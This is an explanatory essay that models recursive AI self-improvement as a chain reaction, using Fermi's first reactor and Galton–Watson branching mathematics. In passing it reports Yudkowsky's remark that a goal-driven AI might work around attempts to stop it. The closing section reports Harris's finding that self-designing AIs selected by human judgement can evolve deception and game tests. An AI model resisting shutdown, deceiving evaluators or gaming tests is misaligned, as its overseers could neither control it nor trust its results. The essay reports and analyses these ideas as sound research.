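# Chain-reaction models of recursive AI self-improvement

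## The chain-reaction comparison and where it came from

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems contributing to the research that produces better AI systems, whether or not humans still take part. Chain-reaction models treat each resulting improvement roughly as physicists treat a splitting atom or epidemiologists treat an infection, as an event that can cause more of the same kind. Modellers use them to study whether the chain dies out or grows.

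Engineers at AI companies already have language models write and debug the code that trains later models. They also use models to produce and grade training examples, and to run experiments that a person has chosen. If the resulting model is better at any of these jobs, it speeds up work on the next one, creating a feedback loop. That feedback can be weak. For example, a tool that makes its developers one per cent faster helps them build its successor, but nobody would expect an explosion from that alone. The important question is how much each round of improvement contributes to the next. A pile of uranium is a useful comparison because the equivalent question about its chain reaction has an exact answer.

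### The multiplication factor

When a neutron hits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus sometimes splits, releasing energy and a few more neutrons. Those can split other nuclei, which release more neutrons, and so on. Many neutrons never split a nucleus because they escape through the surface of the material or impurities absorb them. The U.S. Department of Energy's *The First Reactor* (1982) explains that these losses left physicists unsure in 1941 whether they could make a chain reaction sustain itself.

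The outcome depends on one number, the multiplication factor (m), the average number of new events that one event directly causes. Reactor physicists write it as k, and epidemiologists call it the reproduction number, R. A chain is subcritical when m is below one, critical when m is exactly one, and supercritical when m is above one.

If a chain starts with 100 events and m is 0.9, those events cause 90 more on average, and those cause 81. The 50th generation averages about half an event (100 × 0.9^50), so by then the chain has almost certainly ended or nearly ended. If m is 1.1, the same 100 events cause 110 on average, then 121, and the 50th generation averages about 11,700.

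When the factor is very close to one, the difference between growth and decline takes longer to show. With factors of 0.9994 and 1.0006 (the value the first reactor reached), 50 generations turn 100 events into about 97 and 103, which few instruments could tell apart. After 5,000 generations, the figures are about 5 and 2,000. The threshold is therefore hard to detect at first, even though it sharply separates the long-run outcomes, and how long it stays hard to detect depends on how quickly one generation follows another.

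A subcritical chain can also produce a lot of activity if events keep entering from outside, such as stray neutrons, infected travellers or, for AI, the work of human researchers. Each one sets off its own short chain, and the total settles at a steady level, which is higher the closer m is to one. A lot of activity therefore doesn't prove that m has passed one.

### How Fermi's group built the first pile

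The physicist Enrico Fermi led the group that built Chicago Pile-1, the first nuclear reactor, in a rackets court under the stands of a University of Chicago sports ground. Argonne, the national laboratory that grew out of the Chicago project, counts it as the 31st experimental pile and dates the start of work to 16 November 1942. The workers stacked graphite bricks in layers, with lumps of uranium in every other layer. Graphite slows neutrons, which makes them more likely to split uranium. Each new layer raised m a little because it gave a neutron a better chance of meeting a nucleus before it escaped.

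To avoid reaching the threshold by accident, the physicists left a piece of indium foil near the centre of the pile every night, where neutrons made it radioactive, and measured its radioactivity the next morning. The only source of neutrons was the uranium itself. Fermi's (1952) *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction*, a wartime report that the US government kept secret until 1951, lists the readings layer by layer, and this table shows some of them.

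| Layers | Foil activity (counts per minute) | Effective radius squared, divided by activity |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 390 |
| 25 | 148 | 270 |
| 36 | 470 | 149 |
| 45 | 1,360 | 70 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 25 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 |
| 57 | diverges | – |

The middle column climbs faster and faster, so it's hard to tell from it where the climb becomes unlimited. The right-hand column, the ratio of the squared radius to activity, makes that point easier to find. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, Smyth's official American account of the bomb project, explains why. If the material had a factor of exactly one even in a pile of infinite size, activity at the centre would grow as the square of the radius, and the ratio would stay constant. In better material the ratio falls, reaching zero at the size where activity would become infinite. A straight line through the readings at layers 51 and 54 reaches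 zero just short of layer 56. Fermi's group inserted strips of cadmium, a metal that absorbs neutrons, well before that point, then built up to layer 57 and stopped.

On 2 December Fermi's team drew the last cadmium strip out in stages. Each time, the neutron level rose and then flattened, as it should in a subcritical pile with a steady source. Before the final pull Fermi announced that this time the level would keep rising, and it did. With all the cadmium out, the multiplication factor m was about 1.0006. The level doubled roughly every minute according to Fermi's report, or every two minutes in later accounts. That was slow enough to control by hand because a small share of the neutrons emerge late.

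Readings from the growing pile, together with a theory good enough to show which ratio to plot, settled which side of the threshold a 57-layer pile would fall on. The usual account, which credits calculation in advance, is only partly right. Earlier tests on samples of the material had given values of m that were too low, by about 0.003 or 0.004 on Fermi's estimate. That error is small, but it is at least five times the 0.0006 by which the finished pile exceeded one, so the sample tests alone could not have settled the question. The pile went critical at three quarters of the height that the most cautious estimates had called for.

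### Turing, Good and Yudkowsky

Alan Turing compared minds to atomic piles, as early nuclear reactors were called, in 1950. He was answering Ada Lovelace's objection that a machine can only do what people tell it to do. He conceded that a machine might respond a little to an idea from outside and then go quiet, like a pile below critical size when a neutron enters it. In a large enough pile, the disturbance would grow until it destroyed the pile. Turing thought that most human minds were subcritical, producing on average less than one idea for each idea they received. A small proportion were supercritical and might turn one idea into a whole theory. Animal minds seemed to him definitely subcritical. He then asked, "Can a machine be made to be supercritical?"

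Turing's comparison uses the same arithmetic as later versions, but he applied it to ideas that prompt further ideas inside one mind. Nothing in it builds a better mind. He also relied on it little, and said he did not offer the passage as a convincing argument.

The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on early computer designs, took that step in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), which most writers date to 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion".

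Good was also an expert on cascade processes, in which each individual produces a random number of successors. By 1962 other researchers were applying "Good's theory of cascade processes" to polymers. His famous paragraph on the intelligence explosion gives no sign that he was applying this theory to computers, since it contains no average number of successors and no threshold. He inferred an explosion directly from the premise that a machine "could design better machines". That premise would also hold for a subcritical chain, in which each machine is better than the last by a smaller and smaller margin. The philosopher David Chalmers later named the missing condition the proportionality thesis: a given increase in intelligence must yield an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems that it can design. In chain-reaction terms, this roughly requires m, the average number of successors,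 to be one.

The Chicago pile itself entered the discussion in late 2008, during a long blog debate between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky about whether an AI could improve itself very quickly. In his opening posts, later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013), Hanson argued that tools have always helped to improve other tools, often in closed cycles, but that these bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly. He counted no more than three in history that had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. His example of a burst that ran out was the work of Douglas Engelbart, whose team in the 1960s built computer tools partly to help it build better ones. The team produced the mouse and an early form of hypertext, but Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up.

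In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, Yudkowsky (2008) used Fermi's nuclear pile to show that a cycle repeating the same step can still change behaviour abruptly. Adding a 57th layer of bricks raised the pile's neutron multiplication factor from 0.9994 to 1.0006, past the threshold of 1 above which the reaction grows. He called the analogy to AI inexact because one fission is much like another, whereas a programmer can't apply the same improvement to the same line of code twice. Each improvement has to be new, and there is no common unit for counting them, which is still a problem for anyone who builds these models. He suggested taking a rough, high-level view and estimating the average multiplication factor anyway.

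In the comments on the 2008 post, one reader objected that Fermi had a model that gave a layer number, and that a general warning about surprises is no substitute for such a model. Another, more sympathetic to Yudkowsky, granted that he had not yet produced a model to quantify his prediction, so the story only made a takeoff plausible. That seems a fair assessment of the post.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, tried to sharpen the question, this time with a footnote denying that he meant to argue by analogy at all. He sorted the possible outcomes by a "metaphorical" k:

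- With k below one there is an "intelligence fizzle". Each gain in performance costs exponentially more computing, so the returns from reinvestment shrink and the total converges.
- With k slightly above one there is an "intelligence combustion". AI adds to growth much as earlier inventions did, and the pace rises gradually.
- With k well above one on short timescales there is an "intelligence explosion", in which an AI improves its own software or takes over more hardware without waiting for anyone to build new chip factories.

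These labels are useful, but he didn't define a unit for counting k in any of the three. He also noted that, unlike bricks, which don't push a cadmium rod back out, a capable AI with goals of its own might work around whatever people did to stop it.

*The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It*, tells a longer version of the story and emphasizes how well Fermi understood the pile. He knew where the threshold lay and that a further 0.65 per cent would have made the pile explode, so he went no further, while today's researchers are "very, very far" from modelling AI that well. In a dialogue on the page, one character objects that every such process runs into a limit somewhere, and the other replies that the limit need not be low. The page also says that Fermi could have been wrong. In the Castle Bravo bomb test, a form of lithium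 that the designers had thought was inert reacted, and the yield was three times what they expected. Something similar in the pile might have raised m as the neutron level rose. That possibility matters even more for AI, where nobody has a good reason to think that m stays fixed while the systems change.

### What the comparison claims

The sudden arrival of atomic bombs is a poor reason to expect powerful AI to arrive suddenly, though some readers draw that inference. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, written for the research project AI Impacts, separated the bomb's sudden arrival from its chain reaction. The sudden change was in explosive power. In 1940 nobody had made an explosive twice as effective as TNT, and by 1945 the best was 4,500 times as potent. Grace attributed that jump to the difference between chemical and nuclear energy, with nothing in between, and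 she saw no obvious counterpart in AI. Older explosives also ran on chain reactions, so a chain reaction can't explain why the bomb was so much stronger.

As Grace put it, adding material to a single nuclear pile does little until the pile reaches critical mass, and from then on the reaction runs much faster than the people who assembled it. By analogy, adding intelligence might do little until it reaches a level that starts a chain of improvements. The analogy doesn't show whether such a level exists, when it would be reached, or how capable the systems would be when the chain stops.

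The comparison's claim about speed should also be kept separate from its claim about a threshold. When Chicago Pile-1's multiplication factor passed one, its reaction rate took minutes to double, and people stood next to it operating the controls. A factor above one guarantees growth for as long as it stays above one, but it doesn't by itself determine how fast that growth is.

To turn the comparison into a model, someone has to calculate what a given multiplication factor implies, decide what counts as an event in AI research and which event caused which, and estimate the factor from data. They then have to correct for ideas and resources running out and for the delay before an improvement leads to better research. It is worth asking whether current evidence puts the factor for AI research above or below one only after these steps.

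## Calculating whether a chain dies out or grows

The averages used so far leave out chance. Even if each event causes 1.1 others on average, the first event in a chain may cause none, and the chain ends there. Mathematicians calculate the probability that a chain dies out with the Galton–Watson process, a model first developed to study how surnames disappear.

### Galton's question about surnames

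In the early 1870s Francis Galton wanted to know why the families of eminent men so often died out. Some of his contemporaries thought that comfort and intellect reduced fertility. Alphonse de Candolle had pointed out that chance alone removes a large share of families, so the disappearances were little evidence for this explanation until somebody worked out how many to expect from chance. Galton tried to do this by hand, starting with 10,000 imaginary people, but gave up because the work became "intolerably tedious". He then set the problem for the readers of a mathematical periodical and received one answer, which was wrong, so he turned to his friend Henry Watson, a clergyman and mathematician. Watson and Galton published the result in 1874 as *On the Probability of the Extinction of Families*.

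In Galton's version, every man in a new colony starts with his own surname. The percentage of men with any given number of sons who reach adulthood is the same in every generation. The problem is to find what share of the surnames has died out after a given number of generations.

In Watson's simplest case, a man is equally likely to have no sons, one or two, so the average is exactly one. The number of men stays constant, yet Watson and Galton found that a third of the surnames vanish in the first generation, 48 per cent by the second and about 68 per cent by the fifth. The surviving names have more and more bearers each.

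### The extinction probability

The model needs one input, the offspring distribution: the probabilities p0, p1, p2 and so on that an event causes 0, 1, 2 or more further events. The average of this distribution is the multiplication factor, m = p1 + 2p2 + 3p3 + ... Watson put the whole distribution into one function, now known as its generating function:

f(x) = p0 + p1x + p2x² + p3x³ + ...

Suppose the chain started by any new event dies out with probability x, independently of the others. If an event has two offspring, both of their chains die out with probability x², and if it has three, all three chains die out with probability x³. Adding up these probabilities, each weighted by how likely that number of offspring is, gives f(x), the probability that the whole chain dies out.

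The statistician Cosma Shalizi turns this into a step-by-step calculation in his online notes, *Branching Processes* (2007). Let q1 be the probability that the chain has ended by the first generation. That happens only if the first event causes nothing, so q1 = p0 = f(0). To have ended by the second generation, every offspring of the first event must cause nothing, so q2 = f(q1). Each later value is calculated from the previous one in the same way. The values never fall, because a chain that has ended stays ended, and they can't exceed one, so they settle at some limit q, the probability that the chain ever dies out. Another step at the limit changes nothing, so q = f(q).

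That equation can have more than one solution. One is always x = 1, because the probabilities in the offspring distribution add up to one. The right answer is the smallest non-negative solution, because the calculation starts from zero. If r is any such solution, then f(0) is no larger than f(r), which equals r, because zero is no larger than r and f never falls as x rises. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so the sequence can never exceed r. Since this holds for every non-negative solution, the sequence must converge to the smallest one.

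Whether there is a solution below one depends on m, because m is the slope of f at x = 1. The curve of f never bends downwards, so if m is at or below one, the curve stays above the diagonal line y = x until the two meet at x = 1, and extinction is certain. If m is above one, the curve is below the diagonal just before x = 1. It starts on or above the diagonal at x = 0, so the two must also meet at a smaller value of x, which is the extinction probability. Corral and Font-Clos (2012), in *Criticality and self-organization in branching processes*, mention one trivial exception, in which every event causes exactly one other, so m is one but the chain never ends.

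The Poisson distribution is the usual choice when an event has many separate chances to cause others and each is unlikely to succeed. Its generating function is e^(m(x − 1)). For example, with m = 1.5, starting at 0 and applying the function repeatedly gives 0.223, 0.312, 0.356 and 0.381, and the values settle at 0.417. About 42 per cent of these chains therefore die out, even though the average number of events grows by half in every generation.

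Watson had the right equation but chose the wrong solution. In his second example, each man has up to five sons, and the average is 1.25. Out of every thousand surnames, 237 have disappeared after one generation, 346 after two, 410 after three and 533 after ten, with only six lost in the tenth. The probability that a surname eventually disappears is the equation's smallest solution, about 0.553, so the losses were already close to levelling off. Watson and Galton noted that the male population would grow without limit, but still concluded that all the surnames must eventually disappear, since a lost name never comes back and there is "an additional chance of loss in every successive generation".

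The argument is wrong because a name becomes less likely to be lost as it gains bearers, and endlessly many shrinking chances can add up to a total well below certainty. Anyone who argues that AI self-improvement must eventually stop because each round might fail makes the same mistake.

The French statistician Irénée-Jules Bienaymé already knew the correct answer in 1845, according to *Some Notes on the History of Branching Processes, from my Perspective* (Jagers, 2009). Nobody corrected Watson and Galton for more than fifty years, and Jagers dates the first fully correct statement after their paper to 1930.

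### Below one

A subcritical chain always dies out. On average, the first event causes m others, those cause m² between them, and so on, so the average total is 1 + m + m² + ... = 1/(1 − m). With m = 0.9 the average chain has 10 events, counting the first, and with m = 0.99 it has 100.

Physicists needed the same calculation for neutrons. In 1944, David Hawkins and Stanislaw Ulam, who worked on the bomb at Los Alamos, derived an equation for the whole distribution of chain sizes, which also gives the average. According to Corral and Font-Clos, Hawkins and Ulam seem not to have known about Watson and Galton.

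The average chain size is a poor guide to a typical chain. With Poisson offspring, the first event causes no others in 41 per cent of cases when m = 0.9 and in 37 per cent when m = 0.99. The average is still ten times larger at m = 0.99, because a small number of chains become very long. A later section uses the distribution of chain sizes to look for a nearby threshold.

Subcritical chains rarely survive long, though. The probability that one is still going at generation n eventually falls in proportion to m^n, a result of the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov that *On explicit form of the Kolmogorov constant* (2022) sharpens. The average number of events in generation n, counting chains that have already died out, is also m^n. Dividing this average by the survival probability gives the average for the chains still going, which therefore settles at a constant.

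### Exactly at one

Extinction is still certain at m = 1, but it can take a very long time. *New rates for exponential approximation and the theorems of Rényi and Yaglom* (2009) gives Kolmogorov's estimate that the probability of reaching generation n is approximately 2/(variance × n), where the variance measures how widely the number of offspring spreads around its average. If the number of offspring follows a Poisson distribution with an average of one, the variance is also one, so about 2 per cent of chains reach generation 100 and about 0.2 per cent reach generation 1,000.

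The average number of events per generation, counting chains that have died out, stays at exactly one. If only 2 per cent of chains are alive at generation 100, the surviving chains must therefore average about 50 events each in that generation. More generally, chains alive at generation n average about variance × n/2 events in that generation, where the variance is that of the number of events each event directly triggers. The sizes of these surviving generations follow an exponential distribution. *A 2-spine Decomposition of the Critical Galton-Watson Tree* (2017) gives a new proof of these results.

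Every chain is finite, but the average total size is infinite, because each generation adds one to the expected total and the sum runs over infinitely many generations. If someone ran more and more of these chains and averaged their sizes, the average would tend to keep rising as rarer and larger chains turned up, and would never settle.

### Above one

Supercritical chains can go on forever, but many die out. The table shows what happens to a chain that starts with one event and has Poisson-distributed offspring.

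| m | Average total size | Probability that the chain dies out | Probability that it never ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | infinite | 1 | 0 |
| 1.01 | infinite | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 1.1 | infinite | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| 1.5 | infinite | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| 2 | infinite | 0.20 | 0.80 |

These probabilities depend on the whole offspring distribution, not only on m. Jagers mentions an extinction probability of 0.75 with an average of two children as realistic for past human populations. A Poisson distribution with the same average gives 0.20. The two differ because many people had no children while a few had a lot. A later section discusses the same pattern for rare, large breakthroughs.

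Supercritical chains that die out usually do so early and look just like subcritical ones. With Poisson offspring and a multiplication factor m of 1.1, the chains that die out contain about 11 events on average, much the same as chains with m = 0.9. Seeing a few chains of AI-driven improvement die out would therefore be weak evidence that m was below one, because four out of five would be expected to die out even at m = 1.1.

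The outcome also depends heavily on how many chains start. If ten independent chains start with m = 1.1, the probability that all of them die out is 0.82 to the power of ten, or about 14 per cent. With a hundred chains, it is less than one in a hundred million. In Chicago Pile-1, m was only 1.0006. If neutrons had Poisson offspring, a single stray neutron would have started an unending chain roughly once in 800 attempts, and the actual chance was somewhat lower because fission releases neutrons in batches. But the uranium supplied stray neutrons all the time, so one of them was almost certain to start such a chain.

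AI research probably resembles the pile more than the single surname, at least where progress comes from thousands of small improvements. Chance then mostly averages out, and m determines whether the chain dies out or grows. If a handful of ideas account for most of the progress, the chain can still die out by chance even when m is above one.

### What is sharp at the threshold

People often describe the threshold as a point where everything changes at once, and the table shows that this is only half true.

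The average size of a chain does change sharply at the threshold, m = 1. Below the threshold it is 1/(1 − m), which reaches 1,000 at m = 0.999 and grows without limit as m approaches one. At or above the threshold it is infinite.

Corral and Font-Clos show that when m is just above 1, the probability that a chain lasts forever is approximately 2(m − 1)/variance, so it rises gradually from zero as m passes 1. They compare this to a cooling magnet, whose magnetization appears at a definite temperature but starts from zero and grows as the temperature drops further.

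They also describe an artificial case where the probability of survival does jump. If every event causes either one or two others, the chain can't end, however slightly m exceeds one. It is hard to believe that every event in research would cause another.

The break at m = 1 is even harder to see when a chain is observed for only a limited time. With Poisson offspring, the probability that a chain is still going at generation 100 is about 1.1 per cent for m = 0.99, 1.9 per cent for m = 1 and 3.1 per cent for m = 1.01.

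### Chains that people keep feeding

The chains described so far start once and then continue without outside input. A subcritical chain with an external source, such as the work of human researchers, settles at a steady level instead of dying out, and that level is easy to calculate.

Suppose s events enter in every generation and each event causes m others on average. The next generation then has m times the current number of events plus s. If m is below one, the number levels off at s/(1 − m).

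The U.S. Department of Energy (DOE) teaches this to reactor staff as subcritical multiplication. *Subcritical Multiplication Factor*, part of its reactor-theory handbook, gives an example in which a source adds 100 neutrons per generation to a shut-down reactor with a multiplication factor of 0.6, and the total settles at 250 neutrons per generation. In DOE's *Effect Of Reactivity Changes On Subcritical Multiplication* (1993), a reactor with a source of 1,000 neutrons per second goes from 2,500 per second to about 71,400 when the factor rises from 0.6 to 0.986, although it cannot sustain a reaction at either value.

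A chain also takes longer to settle as m approaches one. The gap between the current level and the final one is multiplied by m in each generation. With m = 0.6, the gap falls to 8 per cent of its original size after five generations, while with m = 0.99 it takes about 69 generations to halve. The next table shows the number of events per generation in three chains, each starting from nothing and receiving 100 new events per generation.

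| Generations | m = 0.99 | m = 1 | m = 1.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 956 | 1,000 | 1,046 |
| 50 | 3,950 | 5,000 | 6,446 |
| 100 | 6,340 | 10,000 | 17,048 |
| 500 | 9,934 | 50,000 | 1.44 million |

After ten generations the three differ by less than ten per cent. The first will level off near 10,000 and the last has no upper limit, but all three rise for a long time.

"Dying out" is a misleading phrase for a chain that humans keep feeding. The level in the formula is the number of new improvements per generation, so a subcritical chain with a steady human source keeps producing improvements at a steady rate, and AI systems keep getting better. The feedback multiplies the human contribution, by a factor of ten at m = 0.9, which would greatly speed up research.

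The human source hasn't been steady, either. AI companies have hired more researchers and bought more computing power for experiments. If the source grows by 10 per cent per generation and m is 0.6, the total eventually grows by 10 per cent per generation too, and stays at 2.2 times the size of the source. The total then grows exponentially even though the chain is subcritical, and its growth rate comes entirely from the source.

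Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches the same conclusion from a model that tracks capability as a continuous quantity instead of counting separate events. Human effort and extra compute can produce fast progress below his threshold, and a system that has only just crossed it may speed up too slowly for anyone to notice. He concludes that rapid progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence that a system has passed the threshold.

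*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines acceleration as self-sustaining only if AI progress would speed up without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. This threshold isn't the same as m = 1 in a count of events, and a later section explains the difference. But holding the source fixed is right in either model, because otherwise a growing source can be mistaken for a strong feedback loop.

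A chain of AI improvements can depend completely on its human source even when earlier improvements cause most of the new ones. At the steady level, other events cause a fraction m of all events, and the source directly causes the remaining 1 − m. So if earlier AI improvements caused nine out of every ten new ones, and the rate was steady, m would be 0.9. Without the human researchers, activity would then halve in about seven generations.

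The simple formula holds only when outside events cause as many further events as inside ones do. For reactors, *Measurement of the Equivalent Fundamental-Mode Source Strength* states that the source neutrons must match the fission neutrons in position, direction and energy. A human insight and a small AI-written speed-up are unlikely to cause the same number of further events, so a careful model may need several types of event.

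### What the calculation assumes

Three assumptions carry most of the weight, and AI research puts all of them in doubt.

- Events are independent. The number of events that one causes has no effect on the number that another causes. In his 1963 book on these processes the mathematician Theodore Harris put it as a rule that the members of the population "must not interfere with one another". He thought this reasonable for neutrons and cosmic rays, and reasonable for living populations only in very restricted circumstances. Research looks closer to the living case. Two teams can find the same trick, in which case the second discovery adds little, and some improvements only work in combination.
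- Every event has the same offspring distribution, and this distribution never changes. Watson called it a hypothesis, and Watson and Galton admitted that accurate statistics would probably show some variation, but expected it to be too slow to matter. Bienaymé took the opposite view of human populations. As Jagers reports, he argued that there were so few people in the world that average reproduction must have moved above and below one over the course of history. In AI the likely direction is downwards if the easy ideas go first, though a new method could push the factor back up.
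- There is no crowding, so an event causes as many others in a population of a million as it would alone. Without this assumption a supercritical chain couldn't grow for ever. Corral and Font-Clos point out that in the model a chain either dies out or grows beyond any limit, with no stable size in between, and that outside factors must prevent this in reality. For AI research the obvious candidate is compute, since a thousand promising ideas need a thousand sets of experiments.

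Watson also treated all the sons in a generation as if they were born at the same time and died at the same time. This simplification doesn't change the answer to whether a chain dies out, because that depends only on how many events each event causes, not on when it causes them. Timing does affect how quickly the chain grows.

These calculations also assume a unit to count, which Yudkowsky found missing for AI. They assume that each unit has one parent, as a son has one father, but most improvements to AI systems have more than one.

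## Choosing what counts as a parent and an offspring in AI research

AI research has no unit as obvious as the sons that Watson and Galton counted. Writers on AI that improves AI have used at least four units, and "reproduction", "death" and "generation" mean something different for each.

| Unit | It reproduces when | It dies when | A generation lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| An idea | it makes another idea possible | nobody builds on it | from one idea to those that follow from it |
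| A model generation | engineers use it to build the next model | its company retires it with no successor | from one model to the next |
| A running copy of an AI researcher | its research lets the same chips run more copies | someone shuts it down | from the research to the extra copies |
| A percentage gain in efficiency | it speeds up research that finds further gains | the gains that come back shrink to nothing | one trip round the feedback loop |

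### Ideas

The parents and offspring Turing had in mind were ideas, which also fit Robin Hanson's picture of progress. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Hanson's view that each new technology gives people another starting point for inventing others, as gears led to the steam engine and the steam engine to the railway.

Ideas have no standard size, but m is the ratio of offspring to parents, so if a historian splits every idea in two, both counts double and m stays the same. Uneven splitting distorts m. For example, if recent papers list every small trick while older ones reported only the main result, m comes out too high.

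Parentage is harder to assign because most new ideas draw on several earlier ones, so the arithmetic of the previous section no longer works. Suppose any two ideas from the same generation have the same small chance of combining into a new one, and that 100 ideas yield 90 on average. The next generations then average roughly 73, 48 and 20, and the chain dies out. With the same chance of combining but 120 ideas at the start, the generations average roughly 130, 152 and 209, and keep growing. The dividing line is 111 ideas. In this example, m therefore rises with the number of ideas, whereas duplicated discoveries lower m as the number of ideas grows.

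### Model generations

Models are much easier to count, since companies name and date them, but the count is nearly useless. A company usually replaces one model with one model, so m is about one whether the successor is slightly or vastly better. The size of the improvement is what matters, and measuring it takes some other unit. Chalmers pointed out that Good's argument was missing a condition on this size. Successive models also aren't independent, because companies learn from each other's releases.

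### Running copies

A company can also count how many copies of an AI researcher it is running. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a loop in which the effective workforce grows as AI systems get better and faster at AI research, and the larger workforce then produces still better systems. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) likens efficiency improvements to population growth among automated researchers, because the same chips then supply more research labour.

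Copies of an AI reproduce indirectly, by doing research that reduces the computing later copies need. Starting a copy doesn't itself count as reproduction, because anyone with spare chips can start a thousand in an afternoon. Suppose 1,000 copies find a way to cut the computing each copy needs by a tenth. The same chips can now run 1,111 copies, but m is not 1.111, because the first 1,000 would have kept running without the research, which added only 111. Whether the process speeds up depends on whether those 111 contribute enough to outweigh the greater difficulty of finding the next tenth.

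The copies also get in each other's way, because they share the chips they run experiments on and may well try the same things when they work on the same problem.

A count of copies also leaves out how capable each copy is. *Efficiency vs Capability* separates efficiency, the research output per unit of compute on tasks that AI can already do, from capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. The benchmark model it criticises lets quantity make up for quality, which implies that enough first-year computer science students would together do better AI research than Alec Radford, the lead author of the first GPT papers. That is hard to believe. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, draw a similar distinction for countries, whose power they expect to depend on both how capable their AI systems are and how many chips they have to run them.

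### Percentage gains

The models in Burtsev and in Cunningham and colleagues use loop strength instead of counting parents and offspring. Loop strength is the percentage gain that comes back after one trip round the loop from a small initial gain of one per cent. If it is 0.6, a one per cent gain brings back 0.6 per cent, then 0.36 per cent and so on, and the total, including the initial gain, approaches 2.5 per cent. If it is 1.2, each return is larger than the one before.

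To measure capability, Burtsev fixes a set of tasks, a standard of quality and the prices of resources, then tracks the factor by which the cost of each task has fallen. He defines capability as the weighted average of the natural logarithms of these factors. If the cost of every task halves, capability rises by about 0.69, the natural logarithm of two.

An improvement can have several parents here. Only the size of the total response matters, so there is no need to credit a new improvement to a particular earlier one. The gains needn't be independent either, as long as they are small, since the effects of small changes roughly add up.

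Measuring gains on a cost scale removes chance from the model. Every one per cent gain leads to some further gain, so a supercritical loop always grows, whereas four out of five chains that start from a single parent die out at m = 1.1 with Poisson offspring. A cost scale also can't measure the gain when a task becomes possible for the first time, because there is no earlier cost to compare with, so it misses part of what *Efficiency vs Capability* means by capability.

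Even so, percentage gains are the most usable of the four units for finding the threshold, unless a few big ideas drive most of the progress. In that case, ideas are the better unit despite their flaws.

### Fuel and neutrons in one variable

In a 2021 discussion with Yudkowsky, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that people will build AI with a modest ability to improve itself before they build AI that does it very well. Yudkowsky answered that even simple continuous models of self-improvement don't behave like that, because there is "a very huge gap in output behavior" between a multiplication factor of 0.999 and one of 1.001.

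One commenter raised an objection, which they called a nitpick, that a nuclear pile has two variables while the simplest models of self-improvement have one. In a pile, the amount of fissile material sets the multiplication factor. The neutrons multiply, but their number doesn't affect whether the pile will go critical. In the models, intelligence both sets the multiplication factor and is the quantity that multiplies.

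In AI research, the growing quantity changes its own growth factor, so an estimate made today may not hold after a few rounds of improvement. Fermi could measure how close the pile was to the threshold while the neutron level was tiny, and his measurement stayed valid as the level rose. He could also adjust the factor separately, using cadmium. An AI research system can cross the threshold without any outside change like the addition of the pile's 57th layer. In one of Burtsev's illustrative scenarios, his parameters give a factor of 0.75 at the start, about 1.06 at its peak and 0.75 again later, and only the rise in capability changes it.

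The commenter suggested fire as a better comparison. A log keeps burning if it releases heat faster than it loses it, and a hotter log releases heat faster. The reaction produces heat and is driven by it, so a process with a single variable can have a threshold too. A match can warm a damp log for a while, much as human researchers can push AI forward for a while, but the log goes cold when the match goes out.

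Unlike a log, which loses heat, AI research keeps its improvements. If human effort stopped while AI was below the threshold, progress would slow, but the systems would not get worse. The closest thing to heat loss is that each further improvement is harder to find. Burtsev also argues against the fixed ignition point that the comparison with fire suggests. In his model, the threshold depends on how the whole research process feeds back on itself, and need not come at any particular level of capability.

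I think his method contains a better reply than the one about fire. It separates the current state of AI research from a small extra gain on top of it. The state sets the factor, as the uranium does, and the extra gain corresponds to the neutrons. This works as long as the gains are too small to change the state much, which is nearly always true in a pile but may hold for only a few rounds in AI.

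### Lineages of AIs that design AIs

A population of AIs also brings the second variable back, since the number of copies can change while the properties of each program stay fixed. Kenneth Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, works this out by adapting the mathematics of natural selection. (Theodore Harris, whose book on branching processes came up earlier, is a different person.)

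The model starts with one program. Each program designs others with probabilities that depend on its own code. People choose each program's fitness, which is the amount of computing given to its descendants, but they don't control the design probabilities. Biological mutations are small, random and roughly reversible, but an AI might design a successor that has little in common with it. Harris therefore places the programs on an endlessly branching tree where no lineage returns to an earlier program.

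In every generation, a program passes on its weight, multiplied by its fitness, to the programs it designs. The total weight is therefore multiplied by the population's average fitness, which is the model's multiplication factor. However, computing is limited, so what matters is each program's share of the total. The model can predict which lineages will fill the available chips, but not whether AI research as a whole is above the threshold.

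A program's long-run share depends on what Harris calls its lineage exponent, the average growth per generation of all its descendants over the long run. A program that is good at designing good designers can therefore overtake one with higher fitness. Suppose program X has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program Y has a fitness of 1 and all its descendants have a fitness of 1.5. After one generation, X's lineage has three times the weight of Y's. After four, Y's lineage is ahead by 3.4 to 3, and it eventually takes over.

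In Harris's basic model, fitness need not rise over time, because each program could design a slightly worse one forever. Harris shows that fitness does rise if every program has at least some fixed probability of producing a "locked" copy of itself, which can only make more copies of itself. If fitness also has an upper limit, the average converges to the highest value that any lineage can reach, because locked copies of the best programs keep their fitness permanently and outgrow everything else. If fitness has no upper limit, low-fitness programs can repeatedly come to make up a large share of the population, even while the average keeps reaching new highs.

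The locking result is less welcome if people judge which programs deserve more computing, because fitness then depends partly on seeming useful. Harris shows that when usefulness and deception both add to fitness, and programs can approach the maximum of both at once, the population ends up maximising both. He suggests replacing human judgement with objective tests, but grants that programs could still game them.

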